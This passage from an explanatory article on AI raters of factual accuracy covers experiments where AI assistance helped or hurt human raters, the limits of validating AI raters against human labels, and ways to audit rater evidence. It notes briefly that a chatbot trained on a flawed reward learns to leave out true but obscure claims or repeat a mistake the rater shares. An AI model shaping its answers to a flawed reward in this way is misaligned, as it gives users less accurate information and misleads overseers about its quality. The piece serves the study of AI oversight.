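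In another version, people saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This neither helped nor hurt. This version required about twice as much reading as any other, so many people may have ignored the arguments.

In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

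Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw evidence did their ratings later than those who didn't. In the last round, raters who had practised but had no help brought the combined result to 90.3%, with fewer ratings per sentence. Evidence alone may therefore have added only about one percentage point. A company that gives its raters an AI assistant should keep testing some of them without it, so that it can tell if the assistant starts to do harm.

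### Who checks the AI rater?

Developers usually validate AI raters against human labels, which contain errors. Suppose an AI rater is right about 95% of claims, the human labels are right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The two will match only 86% of the time, so the AI rater will look worse than it is. An AI rater that is right about only 90% of claims but makes exactly the same mistakes as the people will match every label and look perfect. Developers can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these cases is closer to the truth. Google DeepMind's study has the same weakness, since its reference labels also came from human raters, though carefully chosen ones.

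AI raters may also share blind spots with the models they score. In the binary-reward experiment, a larger Qwen3 model scored the answers of smaller Qwen3 models during training. The researchers reduced this risk by using OpenAI models for most of the final evaluation of factuality.

An AI rater that searches the web depends less on what it learned in training, but it can still make the same mistakes as the chatbot it rates. If both rely on the same wrong page, training on the AI rater's scores will reward the chatbot's mistake.

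The best reply to these objections is that people can check an AI rater's evidence case by case. If the rater stores a quotation and a link with each label, an auditor can open the page and see whether the quotation is there and supports the claim, without having to trust either the AI rater or the original human label. DeepFact's specialists became more accurate when they judged an AI system's challenges to their own labels in this way.

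This works much better for claims that the AI rater accepts, because each comes with a passage the auditor can read. If the AI rater rejected a claim because it found no evidence, the auditor must repeat the search. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, most of VERISCORE's mistakes were also rejections. Rejections deserve more of the auditor's time, because a model trained on a reward that penalises true but obscure claims will learn to leave them out.

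Auditors also need a random sample of the labels the AI rater is sure about. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that about 125 of the AI rater's 236 errors were on sentences above the confidence threshold. The system never sent those sentences to human raters, so even perfect raters would have missed the errors.
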